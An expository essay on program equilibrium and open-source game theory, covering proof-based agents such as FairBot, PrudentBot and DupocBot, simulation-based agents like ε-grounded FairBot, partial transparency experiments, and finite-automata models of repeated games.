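| **PrudentBot** against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

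The actions always settle, because a □ statement that is false at some level is false at every higher level, so it can change only once. If no □ statement changes between one level and the next, none will ever change again. When the formulas contain *b* such statements, the actions settle by level *b*. Two of the authors wrote a program that does these calculations, and according to Critch and colleagues it is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

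An earlier paper, *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), wrote strategies as decision trees whose branches could depend on what the other player does, including in the future. These strategies don't guarantee a single outcome. Two players who each cooperate if the other does have two consistent outcomes, and some other pairs of strategies have none. The paper also showed that checking whether any outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. Modal agents have exactly one outcome because a □ statement at one level depends only on the levels below it.

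### The need to ask about third parties

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, using a question about how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can do the same without asking about some third party. If a modal agent X asks only how its opponent acts towards X, and X provably cooperates with FairBot, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

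Since X provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot finds a proof of this and provably cooperates with X. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X. X has no other information about either opponent, so its formula gives the same result for both.

Without third parties, modal agents can't tell an opponent that cooperates conditionally from one that always cooperates. As a result, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 unit less than it could whenever it meets CooperateBot. In bargaining, the corresponding distinction would be between an opponent that concedes only in return for a concession and one that would have conceded anyway.

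### Why no program is best against everyone

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against each of the opponents so far, but no program can be optimal when any program can be an opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

The modal language rules out that opponent but allows others that do similar damage. Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. More generally, if two modal agents X and Y ever act differently towards the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.

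Modal agents also have difficulty with slow opponents. WaitFairBot defects at every level up to some number K, then cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. Until level K, it behaves just like DefectBot. So for any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a K large enough that the agent has already settled on defection when WaitFairBot's test begins. Both then defect for good, although an agent that waited longer before settling could have achieved mutual cooperation.

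A program that no modal agent can exploit may also be exploitable by an opponent written in a richer language. JustBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it acts exactly as FairBot does, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that compares texts can cooperate only with exact copies of FairBot and defect against all other programs, including JustBot. JustBot would cooperate with that program and get 0.

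Economists had found related limits for general programs much earlier. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, and that a similar result holds even if all the machines are economic optimisers. The demand game shows how such failures arise. Suppose a program R always made the best demand against any opponent. An opponent could run R to find out what R will demand against it. If R will demand 5, the opponent demands 4, and R should have demanded 6. If R will demand anything else, the opponent demands 5, and R should have demanded 5.

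Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reached a more hopeful result by narrowing the problem. Two players who know each other's algorithms can act rationally, and will play a Nash equilibrium, if they face only games from a certain solvable class and only opponents whose algorithms are also rational. This helps little with strangers, since a player must first know that the stranger's algorithm is rational.

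The difficulty remains when the game is repeated. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) shows that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. PrudentBot's failure to be optimal is therefore not evidence that a richer language would contain an optimal program.

### Searches with a limit

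A real program has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on proof length. DupocBot(*k*) looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. CupodBot(*k*) has the same kind of limit.

The proof-length budget matters even against the simplest opponents. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit into ten characters. With a budget of a billion characters, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. DupocBot(10) defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, because it can't prove in ten characters that its opponent cooperates.

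Two DupocBots cooperate if their budget is large enough, but this takes a new version of Löb's theorem, because the original covers proofs of any length. Critch supplied one. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement that depends on *k*. Then:

if ⊢ □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then ⊢ *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold.

A proof of *p*(*k*) that is at most *f*(*k*) characters long is enough to make *p*(*k*) true. The function *f*(*k*) must grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, assuming that proving a given proof exists takes only proportionally more characters than writing that proof out. For DupocBot, *p*(*k*) is the statement that DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The condition holds because DupocBot(*k*) cooperates if there is a proof of cooperation within its budget of *k* characters.

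This works because one general proof covers all large budgets. To apply it to a particular budget *k*, a program must write *k* into the proof, which takes roughly as many characters as *k* has digits. Raising the budget from a million characters to a billion adds only three digits each time the number appears, so the budget soon exceeds the proof's length.

Critch extended the result to programs with different authors and different budgets. Each program has a basic budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer code are longer. If the allowance grows fast enough and both basic budgets exceed some threshold, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within their limits will cooperate with each other.

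Searching for a proof takes most of the computing time. Critch and colleagues' DupocBot tries every string in alphabetical order, so the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of just 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the programmer can choose the search order. If both programs try a known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once. However, that proof has to fit the code of both programs, so their programmers have less freedom to write them differently. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer.

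Better searching doesn't help if the opponent's behaviour has no proof of manageable length. DupocBot defects whenever its search fails, whatever the cause. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards players whose cooperation is easy to verify and gives nothing to those who submit "spaghetti code". But an opponent that would have cooperated gets 0 if DupocBot can't analyse it, just as CooperateBot does against a defector. CupodBot instead cooperates when its search fails, so a defector whose code is hard to analyse gets 4 from it.

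Large neural networks, such as those behind language models, are an extreme case. If a network makes no random choices, a full record of its calculations on a given input proves what it will output. But a network with 100 billion weights can perform that many multiplications for each word it produces, so the record would be far too long for DupocBot to find. Nobody knows how to extract a short proof from the weights. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their small programs and large networks, and they expect some help from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. Until interpretability methods can produce short proofs, DupocBot will defect against a language model even if the model always cooperates.

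### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They rejected one argument for this conjecture, which is that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two should take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. The problem is that the exchange doesn't extend to the proof checker that both programs use, so a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

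Duclaux and colleagues repaired the argument in November 2026 by constructing a proof system in which this can't happen. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives a valid proof, of the same length, of the original statement with its symbols swapped. A search for one statement therefore succeeds within a given budget if and only if a search for the other does.

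Exchanging the two actions in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so the same two programs face each other as before. This means that they must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. It gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0, at every budget. The proof is for this particular system, and a system that treated the two actions differently would need a separate proof.

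Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a proof assistant. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. Lean checks every step, so a reader has to trust only the basic definitions and the software. Duclaux and colleagues also replaced Critch's assumption about how much work it takes to prove that a proof exists with a weaker bound that they proved. Under this bound, the work grows at most as the 16th power of the proof's length, which they showed is enough for DupocBot to cooperate with its copy.

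They also corrected a mistake experts had made about DIMCID, a program only a few lines long that defects if it proves the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had set it as an easy exercise and answered that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true, whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough.

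### Proving that a search fails

Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main comparison remain undecided. In each, one program can find the proof it needs only if it can show that another program's search fails. Such a proof can be longer than the search's budget.

Suppose that whenever a search through all proofs of at most *k* characters fails, one of those proofs shows what the program does as a result. Consider a program that searches them for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects. By assumption, a proof of at most *k* characters shows that it defects, but the search would have found that proof, so the assumption is false.

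This matters most for PrudentBot, which must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is DupocBot, that means proving that DupocBot's search fails. The original PrudentBot could use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A program with a budget has to rely on a larger budget instead of a stronger theory, and there is no general rule for how much larger the budget must be.

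Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot with a single budget for both searches. It still defects against CooperateBot, but how it treats DupocBot and its own copy depends on an open problem in logic, which is whether a proof of about *n* characters can show that the axioms lead to no contradiction within *n* characters. If such proofs fit within the budget, PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots; otherwise, both pairs defect. PrudentBot may therefore have to give up cooperation with other conditional cooperators to gain its extra unit from CooperateBot.

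DupocBot's rule doesn't involve third parties, so it avoids this problem with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including DupocBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. When they assumed that the missing proofs are too long, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% reached full cooperation. They then returned to the first assumption and added two programs, one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against CupodBot. With these additions, 97.5% reached full cooperation, and some of the remaining populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

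## What is lost when a program can only run its opponent?

DupocBot defects against any opponent it can't prove things about, even a large neural network that always cooperates. A program that runs its opponent avoids this problem because it doesn't need to analyse the opponent's code. It gives the code the same input as in the real game, waits for an action and responds to it.

The obvious rule is to run the opponent and copy its action. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, which return an action immediately. But when two copies of this program play each other, neither ever chooses an action, because each run starts another.

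### Stopping at random

Two programs that each run the other can loop forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1. The first has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs the second, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates at once. Each program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. The expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9. About one game in 200 needs 50 or more.

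To see whether another program could do better against ε-grounded FairBot, let *q* be the probability that it cooperates. The simulated opponent gets the same input as the real one but makes its own random choices, so it also cooperates with probability *q*. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The opponent gets 3 from this cooperation and 1 from its own defection, so on average it earns

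3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3ε + *q*(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. With ε = 0.1, DefectBot earns only 1.3. A smaller ε reduces what defectors earn but makes the simulations longer.

| ε | Expected nested simulations between two copies | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot |
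|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| **0.01** | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

ε-grounded FairBot is not quite unexploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with a defector. But it needs very little coordination. The opponent's text makes no difference, only its behaviour, and the two players don't have to choose the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* states that any two values up to 2/3 will do, and one of them can even be 0.

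Long chains of simulations can still lead to defection that neither owner wanted. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's simulated action but defects if the simulation takes too long, as it can against ε-grounded FairBot. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a good compiler could detect that the two programs will only pass "cooperate" back up the chain, and skip the simulations.

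Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The innermost simulation resembles the first round of a repeated game, in which tit-for-tat cooperates, and every program above it copies its opponent's last move. The same method turns any strategy for a repeated two-player game into a program, as long as the strategy depends only on the opponent's last action. Grim trigger doesn't qualify because it depends on whether the opponent has ever defected. The resulting program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how exploitable it is.

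### The trouble with a second simulation

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this by checking two things about its opponent, but a program that simulates can't easily make a second check. Suppose each program starts two simulations instead of one whenever it doesn't stop at once. With ε = 0.1, each run then starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow. Let *f* be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if the program stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*². The solution that applies is *f* = ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9, so the program never chooses an action in eight cases out of nine.

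To avoid nested simulations, the forum post's tester runs the opponent against a simpler program, CooperateBot, and cooperates if the opponent does. This finishes quickly, but an exploiter can check whether the other program's move depends on its opponent, then cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the tester. The post concludes that an opponent can always spot a test that uses a naive strategy. PrudentBot's test has a similar gap. A program that defects only against DefectBot passes it, so PrudentBot gets 3 instead of 4.

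Oesterheld is not sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake. He told Filan that a clever player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 when it meets the first program but loses the second program's cooperation. But if a careless author had submitted CooperateBot, he would expect it to be just a poor program, and defecting against it would be better.

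Games with three or more players raise the same difficulty, because a program would ideally simulate all its opponents. Simulating one at random is sometimes enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this sustains cooperation for ε up to 1/3, because a program that defects in response punishes all the others, including whoever defected first.

Simulation fails when a punishment must target one particular player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a game in which player 1 can punish player 2 by moving 3 units from player 2 to player 3, or punish player 3 by moving them the other way. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

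### Making all the simulations stop together

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve both problems by controlling the random choices inside the simulations. In their model, each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.87, 0.31, 0.04. The fourth number is the first one below ε, so the program acts as if it were in round 4 of a repeated game. It runs every program, including itself, on shortened lists:

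- For round 3, the list begins 0.87, 0.31, 0.04.
- For round 2, the list begins 0.31, 0.04.
- For round 1, the list begins 0.04, so the programs act without running anything.

All the simulations stop at the same number, however many players there are. The program gets a full history of three rounds and chooses its real action in response, so it can use grim trigger or any other strategy for a repeated game. A simulated program can't tell that it is being simulated, just as a player in a repeated game that ends at random doesn't know which round is the last.

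The method is slow if a program repeats work. With three players, the program in this example starts 63 runs, including runs nested inside other runs, but only nine are different. Each extra round multiplies the number of runs by about four, and the average running time is infinite even though the program is certain to finish. If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

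If all players receive the same list of random numbers, programs that can only run their opponents can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than its threat point. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem for programs that compare texts, which also covers payoffs exactly at the threat point. It goes further in one respect, because the players can use the shared numbers to coordinate their actions, for example by randomly choosing who gets the better deal. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a related setup where the agents watch a single simulation together. That simulation contains further simulations, each with a small chance of failing so that the series ends.

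The players could generate the shared numbers themselves, without a third party. Each player could put its own random list into its program, and the programs could add the lists together and keep only the part of each sum after the decimal point. If the other players choose their lists at random, no player can influence the result through its own choice of list. But real lists are finite, so there is a last possible round, and a program that recognised it could safely defect.

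Players also have to agree on more than with the original ε-grounded FairBot. If they use slightly different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the simulations no longer correspond to a single repeated game. Programs must also be ready to punish an opponent for making private random choices, which the other players can't predict. In the interview, Oesterheld accepted the need for coordination as a drawback of the new design.

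### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, it must use them to simulate its opponents. Its prediction of an opponent can then differ from what the opponent does, and two players can reach different conclusions about a third.

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, it gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

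Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It can base the decision on a random number that stays fixed throughout any one opponent's simulations, so each opponent sees it defect in every round or in none. Each of the other pirates then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time it gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it doesn't, an average of 13, so it averages at least 10.75 overall. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, and its average is about 10.66 at worst. Both averages are above 10, so cooperation isn't stable. With shared numbers and a small ε, both opponents would almost always hire lawyers exactly when pirate 1 defected, and its average would fall to about 9.25.

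A better program of the same kind might still have worked, so Cooper and colleagues studied a much larger class. They call a program simulationist if all it does with the other players' programs is run them against one another or against other simulationist programs. The limit on opponents stops a program from getting information about a text indirectly. Without it, a program could run ε-grounded FairBot against a third program that cooperates if its opponent's text contains a certain word. ε-grounded FairBot would usually copy the third program's move, revealing whether its own text contained the word.

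Some simulationist programs sustain outcomes that the ones with shortened lists can't. In one trust game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Any money sent doubles, and player 2 then returns either $4 or nothing. Player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program runs it twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. One simulation would not be enough, because player 2 could then submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2. With two simulations, that program would average only about $1.69. Player 1 can run several simulations here because player 2's program doesn't run anything itself.

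Simulationist programs that don't punish one another by running forever cannot keep the three pirates cooperating without shared random numbers. The proof uses a program's depth, the number of nested levels of simulation it runs, which may depend on its random numbers. If a pirate defects only at depth *d* or more, another pirate can detect this only at depth *d* + 1 or more.

1. Take the largest *d* that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose it defects whenever it does.
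2. An unpunished defection gains 4, and a punishment costs 1. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must detect the defection at least three quarters of the time, so it must reach depth *d* + 1 that often.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at those depths. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must reach depth *d* + 2 at least three quarters of the time to deter it.
4. But *d* was the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches so often, so the assumption that cooperation was stable is false.

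The loss depends on the game. Cooper and colleagues prove that their own programs need no shared numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, because a player's payoff is the 1 it may keep plus the 3 it may receive. Average payoffs in these games are the same whether or not detections coincide.

The demand game isn't of this kind, because a demand earns nothing unless it is compatible with the other player's. Programs that compare texts can sustain a wasteful outcome in which both players demand 3. Cooper and colleagues' programs can't do this without shared numbers. If player 1 demands 7 with probability *q*, player 2 detects this with probability *q* at most, and can then demand all 10. Player 1 earns at least (1 − *q*)(3 + 4*q*), which is about 3.06 when *q* is 1/8. If both players demand 4, similar cheating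 gains nothing, since (1 − *q*)(4 + 2*q*) is always below 4. More generally, two fixed demands are unstable whenever the unclaimed units exceed one player's share. Every split that adds up to 10 remains stable, fair or not, so in bargaining these programs lose some wasteful outcomes but no division of the whole amount.

### When a prover meets a simulator

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that searches for proofs cooperates with one that simulates. Oesterheld's note on compatibility shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, assuming an unlimited proof search. Let S be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If S has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying FairBot. So the axioms prove □S → S, and by Löb's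 theorem they prove S. FairBot finds this proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument is simpler for CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". ε-grounded FairBot's code makes this statement true almost by definition, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require defection against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95. A similar change can't help CliqueBot, because it defects against every text except its own.

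With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of these four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot) cooperate and are in equilibrium. Their owners don't have to agree on a method or a program text. In the interview, Filan suggested combining the methods in one program that first tries to prove something about its opponent and simulates the opponent if that fails. Oesterheld expects that such a mixture, with shared random numbers, could sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows, but he knew of no published proof.

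### Seeing only part of the program

A simulator still has access to the opponent's actual program. Often a player knows less, perhaps only which company wrote the program or how it behaved in some trials. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief instead of the opponent's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program on a fixed list of those the opponent could have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. Under full transparency, the belief gives the true program a probability of 1, and with no transparency, every program produces the same belief.

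They then ask when this information matters. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent learns. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, the list must contain a program that looks the same to the opponent as the submitted one and takes that action when given that belief.

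If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the ordinary game's Nash equilibria without randomisation. Suppose a player's action is not a best reply to the opponent's action. The player can switch to a program that looks the same but plays a best reply. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before and so takes the same action. The player therefore does better by switching, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.

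In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In the demand game, the players can no longer sustain wasteful outcomes such as both demanding 3, but they still have no basis for choosing a particular split.

The theorem also explains when trials are useful. If a player knows only how the opponent's program behaved on certain test inputs, the opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if a program can't distinguish the tests from the real game. ε-grounded FairBot meets this condition because its simulation uses the same input as the real game, but the test against CooperateBot doesn't meet it.

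For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues relied on experiments. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. They used the same eight programs as in their population simulations with full transparency. Each program cooperated if it assigned a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. They call α the program's caution.

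Partial information can make a careful program exploitable. If α is 0.5 and DupocBot assigns equal probability to facing a copy of itself and facing DefectBot, it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, DupocBot gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that information about the opponent removes. They tried two kinds of information, one based on how differently programs behave and one on how much their code differs. At each level of transparency, they calculated the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

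Cooperation appeared suddenly. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution | Kind of information | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Code | 0.07 |
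| **0.5** | Behaviour | 0.14 |
| **0.8** | Behaviour | 0.48 |
| **1** | Either | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs, the payoffs, and the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget. If those proofs do fit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Every possible opponent is one of the eight known programs, so the results don't cover encounters with unknown ones.

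Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves the outcomes that less transparency can sustain. A wider range of stable outcomes is also not necessarily good for the players. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many outcomes in which a player does very badly. He thinks that programs with less information about each other may have fewer equilibria, which could make it easier for the players to settle on a good one.

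## What happens to threats when strategies must be kept small?

Since the 1980s, economists have also studied reducing the number of equilibria by assuming that players prefer simple strategies. In their models, players choose finite automata to play a repeated game, and each state in an automaton slightly lowers its player's payoff. This rules out many equilibria, but also some of the threats that keep cooperation stable.

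### A state that nobody uses

Suppose two players choose the grim trigger for a Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats forever. Both cooperate in every round and get 3. Neither machine ever enters its defecting state, so either player could delete that state and be left with CooperateBot, which also gets 3 but has only one state. Even a slight preference for fewer states makes this worth doing. But the opponent can then switch to DefectBot and get 4 in every round. Two grim triggers are therefore not an equilibrium when players prefer fewer states, and neither are two copies of tit-for-tat.

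A player deletes the grim trigger's defecting state only because keeping it carries a penalty and earns nothing. The restriction to automata doesn't cause the problem. Rubinstein notes that if states carry no penalty, finite automata can sustain practically every pair of average payoffs above the players' threat points. The threat isn't hard to analyse either, since anyone who sees the grim trigger's diagram can tell that it punishes defection.

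### Choosing a machine once, or again every round

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, players care first about their long-run average payoff and prefer a machine with fewer states only when payoffs are equal. Each state counts against a machine in every round, whether or not the machine uses it. Players can also replace their machines during the game, so a solution is a pair of machines that neither player wants to change at the start or after any later round.

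Under these assumptions, lasting mutual cooperation is impossible. The players either always defect or end up taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. In the simplest version of turn-taking, each machine has a "give" state and a "take" state. In the give state, the machine cooperates and then always moves to the take state. In the take state, it defects and returns to the give state only after the opponent has cooperated. If one machine starts by giving and the other by taking, each player's payoff alternates between 0 and 4, averaging 2.

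Neither player can do better. DefectBot would average 1 against such a machine, because the machine would stay in its take state. CooperateBot would need one fewer state but would alternate between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. The threat survives because the machine uses the same state to punish and to collect the 4. Rubinstein compares this to real institutions and abilities, which tend to decay if nobody uses them regularly.

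In Rubinstein and Abreu's *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988), players choose their machines only once, before the game begins. Full cooperation is then possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. On one diagonal, play mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so both players get the same average, between 1 and 3. On the other, the players take turns defecting, and their averages add up to 4, with each above 1.

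Other mixtures fail because they make a player count unnecessarily. Suppose the plan is a cycle of four rounds. Both players cooperate in the first two, only player 1 cooperates in the third and only player 2 in the fourth. Player 1 could use three states to count its three rounds of cooperation, but it needs only one, in which it cooperates until player 2 defects. That defection comes in the third round and signals that it is player 1's turn to defect. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compares the players to two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can watch the first instead of counting.

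In equilibrium, then, whenever one player repeats an earlier action, the other must repeat the action it played at that time. The pairs of actions played must therefore all lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. The two machines must also have the same number of states, since a player who tracks the opponent's current state needs no other memory to play a best reply.

### Showing the threat first

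A machine can keep its threat by using it at the start. Rubinstein's example has one state that defects and one that cooperates, and it starts in the defecting state. It switches states whenever the opponent defects and stays in the same state whenever the opponent cooperates. When two copies play each other, both defect in the first round, which moves both to the cooperating state, and they cooperate from then on. The table shows what an opponent earns on average in the long run.

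| Opponent | Against the grim trigger | Against the machine that starts by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **An exact copy** | 3 | 3 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 2.5 |

An owner who deletes the defecting state now gets 0 instead of 3, because the opponent's machine keeps defecting until it sees a defection. The threat is milder than the grim trigger's, but 2.5 is still less than 3. If players value later payoffs less, the threat works as long as a one-round delay reduces a payoff's value by less than half.

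This machine also explains why the two papers don't conflict. After the first round, the players have shown their threats and won't use their defecting states again. The 1986 model lets them choose new machines at that point, so each would delete its defecting state and cooperation would collapse. The 1988 model doesn't allow this change. Players in a program game are committed in the same way because they submit their programs only once, but an agent that keeps rewriting its own code to save resources is not.

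Evolution may also favour such machines. Binmore and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, call this machine TAT-FOR-TIT and show that a population containing only copies of it is viable under their modified definition of evolutionary stability. When they allow populations that mix different machines, only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable.

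When programs can read each other, a threat can survive without being carried out. CliqueBot never uses its instruction to defect when it meets a copy of itself, but if one owner deletes that instruction to shorten the program, the texts no longer match and the other CliqueBot defects. FairBot does not protect its opponent's threat in this way, because it cooperates with CooperateBot. If players are penalised for each line of code, a player who expects to meet FairBot will submit CooperateBot, and the opponent can then gain by switching to DefectBot. PrudentBot would defect against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with FairBot, so its opponent could switch to FairBot to shorten their program, and the same problem would follow.

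Another of Rubinstein's examples shows what players gain by seeing plans that are never carried out. In each round, player 1 can take 2 and leave player 2 with nothing, or trust player 2. If trusted, player 2 either gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and keeps 1, or gives 1 and keeps 3. Suppose the machines can respond only to what actually happens, and player 2 always gives player 1 the 3 when trusted. Player 2 then needs only one state, and player 1 has no reason to keep a threat. But without a threat, player 2 does better by keeping 3, so in the only equilibrium player 1 takes the 2 in every round. If player 1 could also see what player 2 would have done in the rounds without trust, trust could be part of an equilibrium.

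These results depend on the game and on how complexity is measured. Rubinstein describes a variant by Banks and Sundaram in which players also try to reduce the number of arrows between states, a measure of how closely a machine monitors its opponent. Mutual defection is then the only outcome left in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, Lee and Sabourian (2005), in *Efficiency in Negotiation*, cite repeated games in which penalising states rules out no payoffs.

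### Hiding which machine is in use

Rubinstein and Abreu don't let players choose their machines at random. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, allow this and give each state a real cost, which can be tiny but not zero. Together, these two changes bring back the full range of payoffs in which each player gets more than its threat point. (They consider only threat points that the opponent can enforce without randomising.)

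One of their examples is a cycle of six rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players defect once, both cooperate twice, and then only player 1 cooperates for three rounds. The averages are 7/6 for player 1 and 19/6 for player 2, which lie on neither diagonal. The players reach this cycle in three steps:

1. Both defect for a very long time, which shows that each machine can punish.
2. Both go through a long fixed sequence of blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection, which Hernández and Solan call babbling.
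3. Both repeat the six-round cycle, mostly by reusing a few states from the babbling phase. Each player chooses at random which states its machine will reuse.

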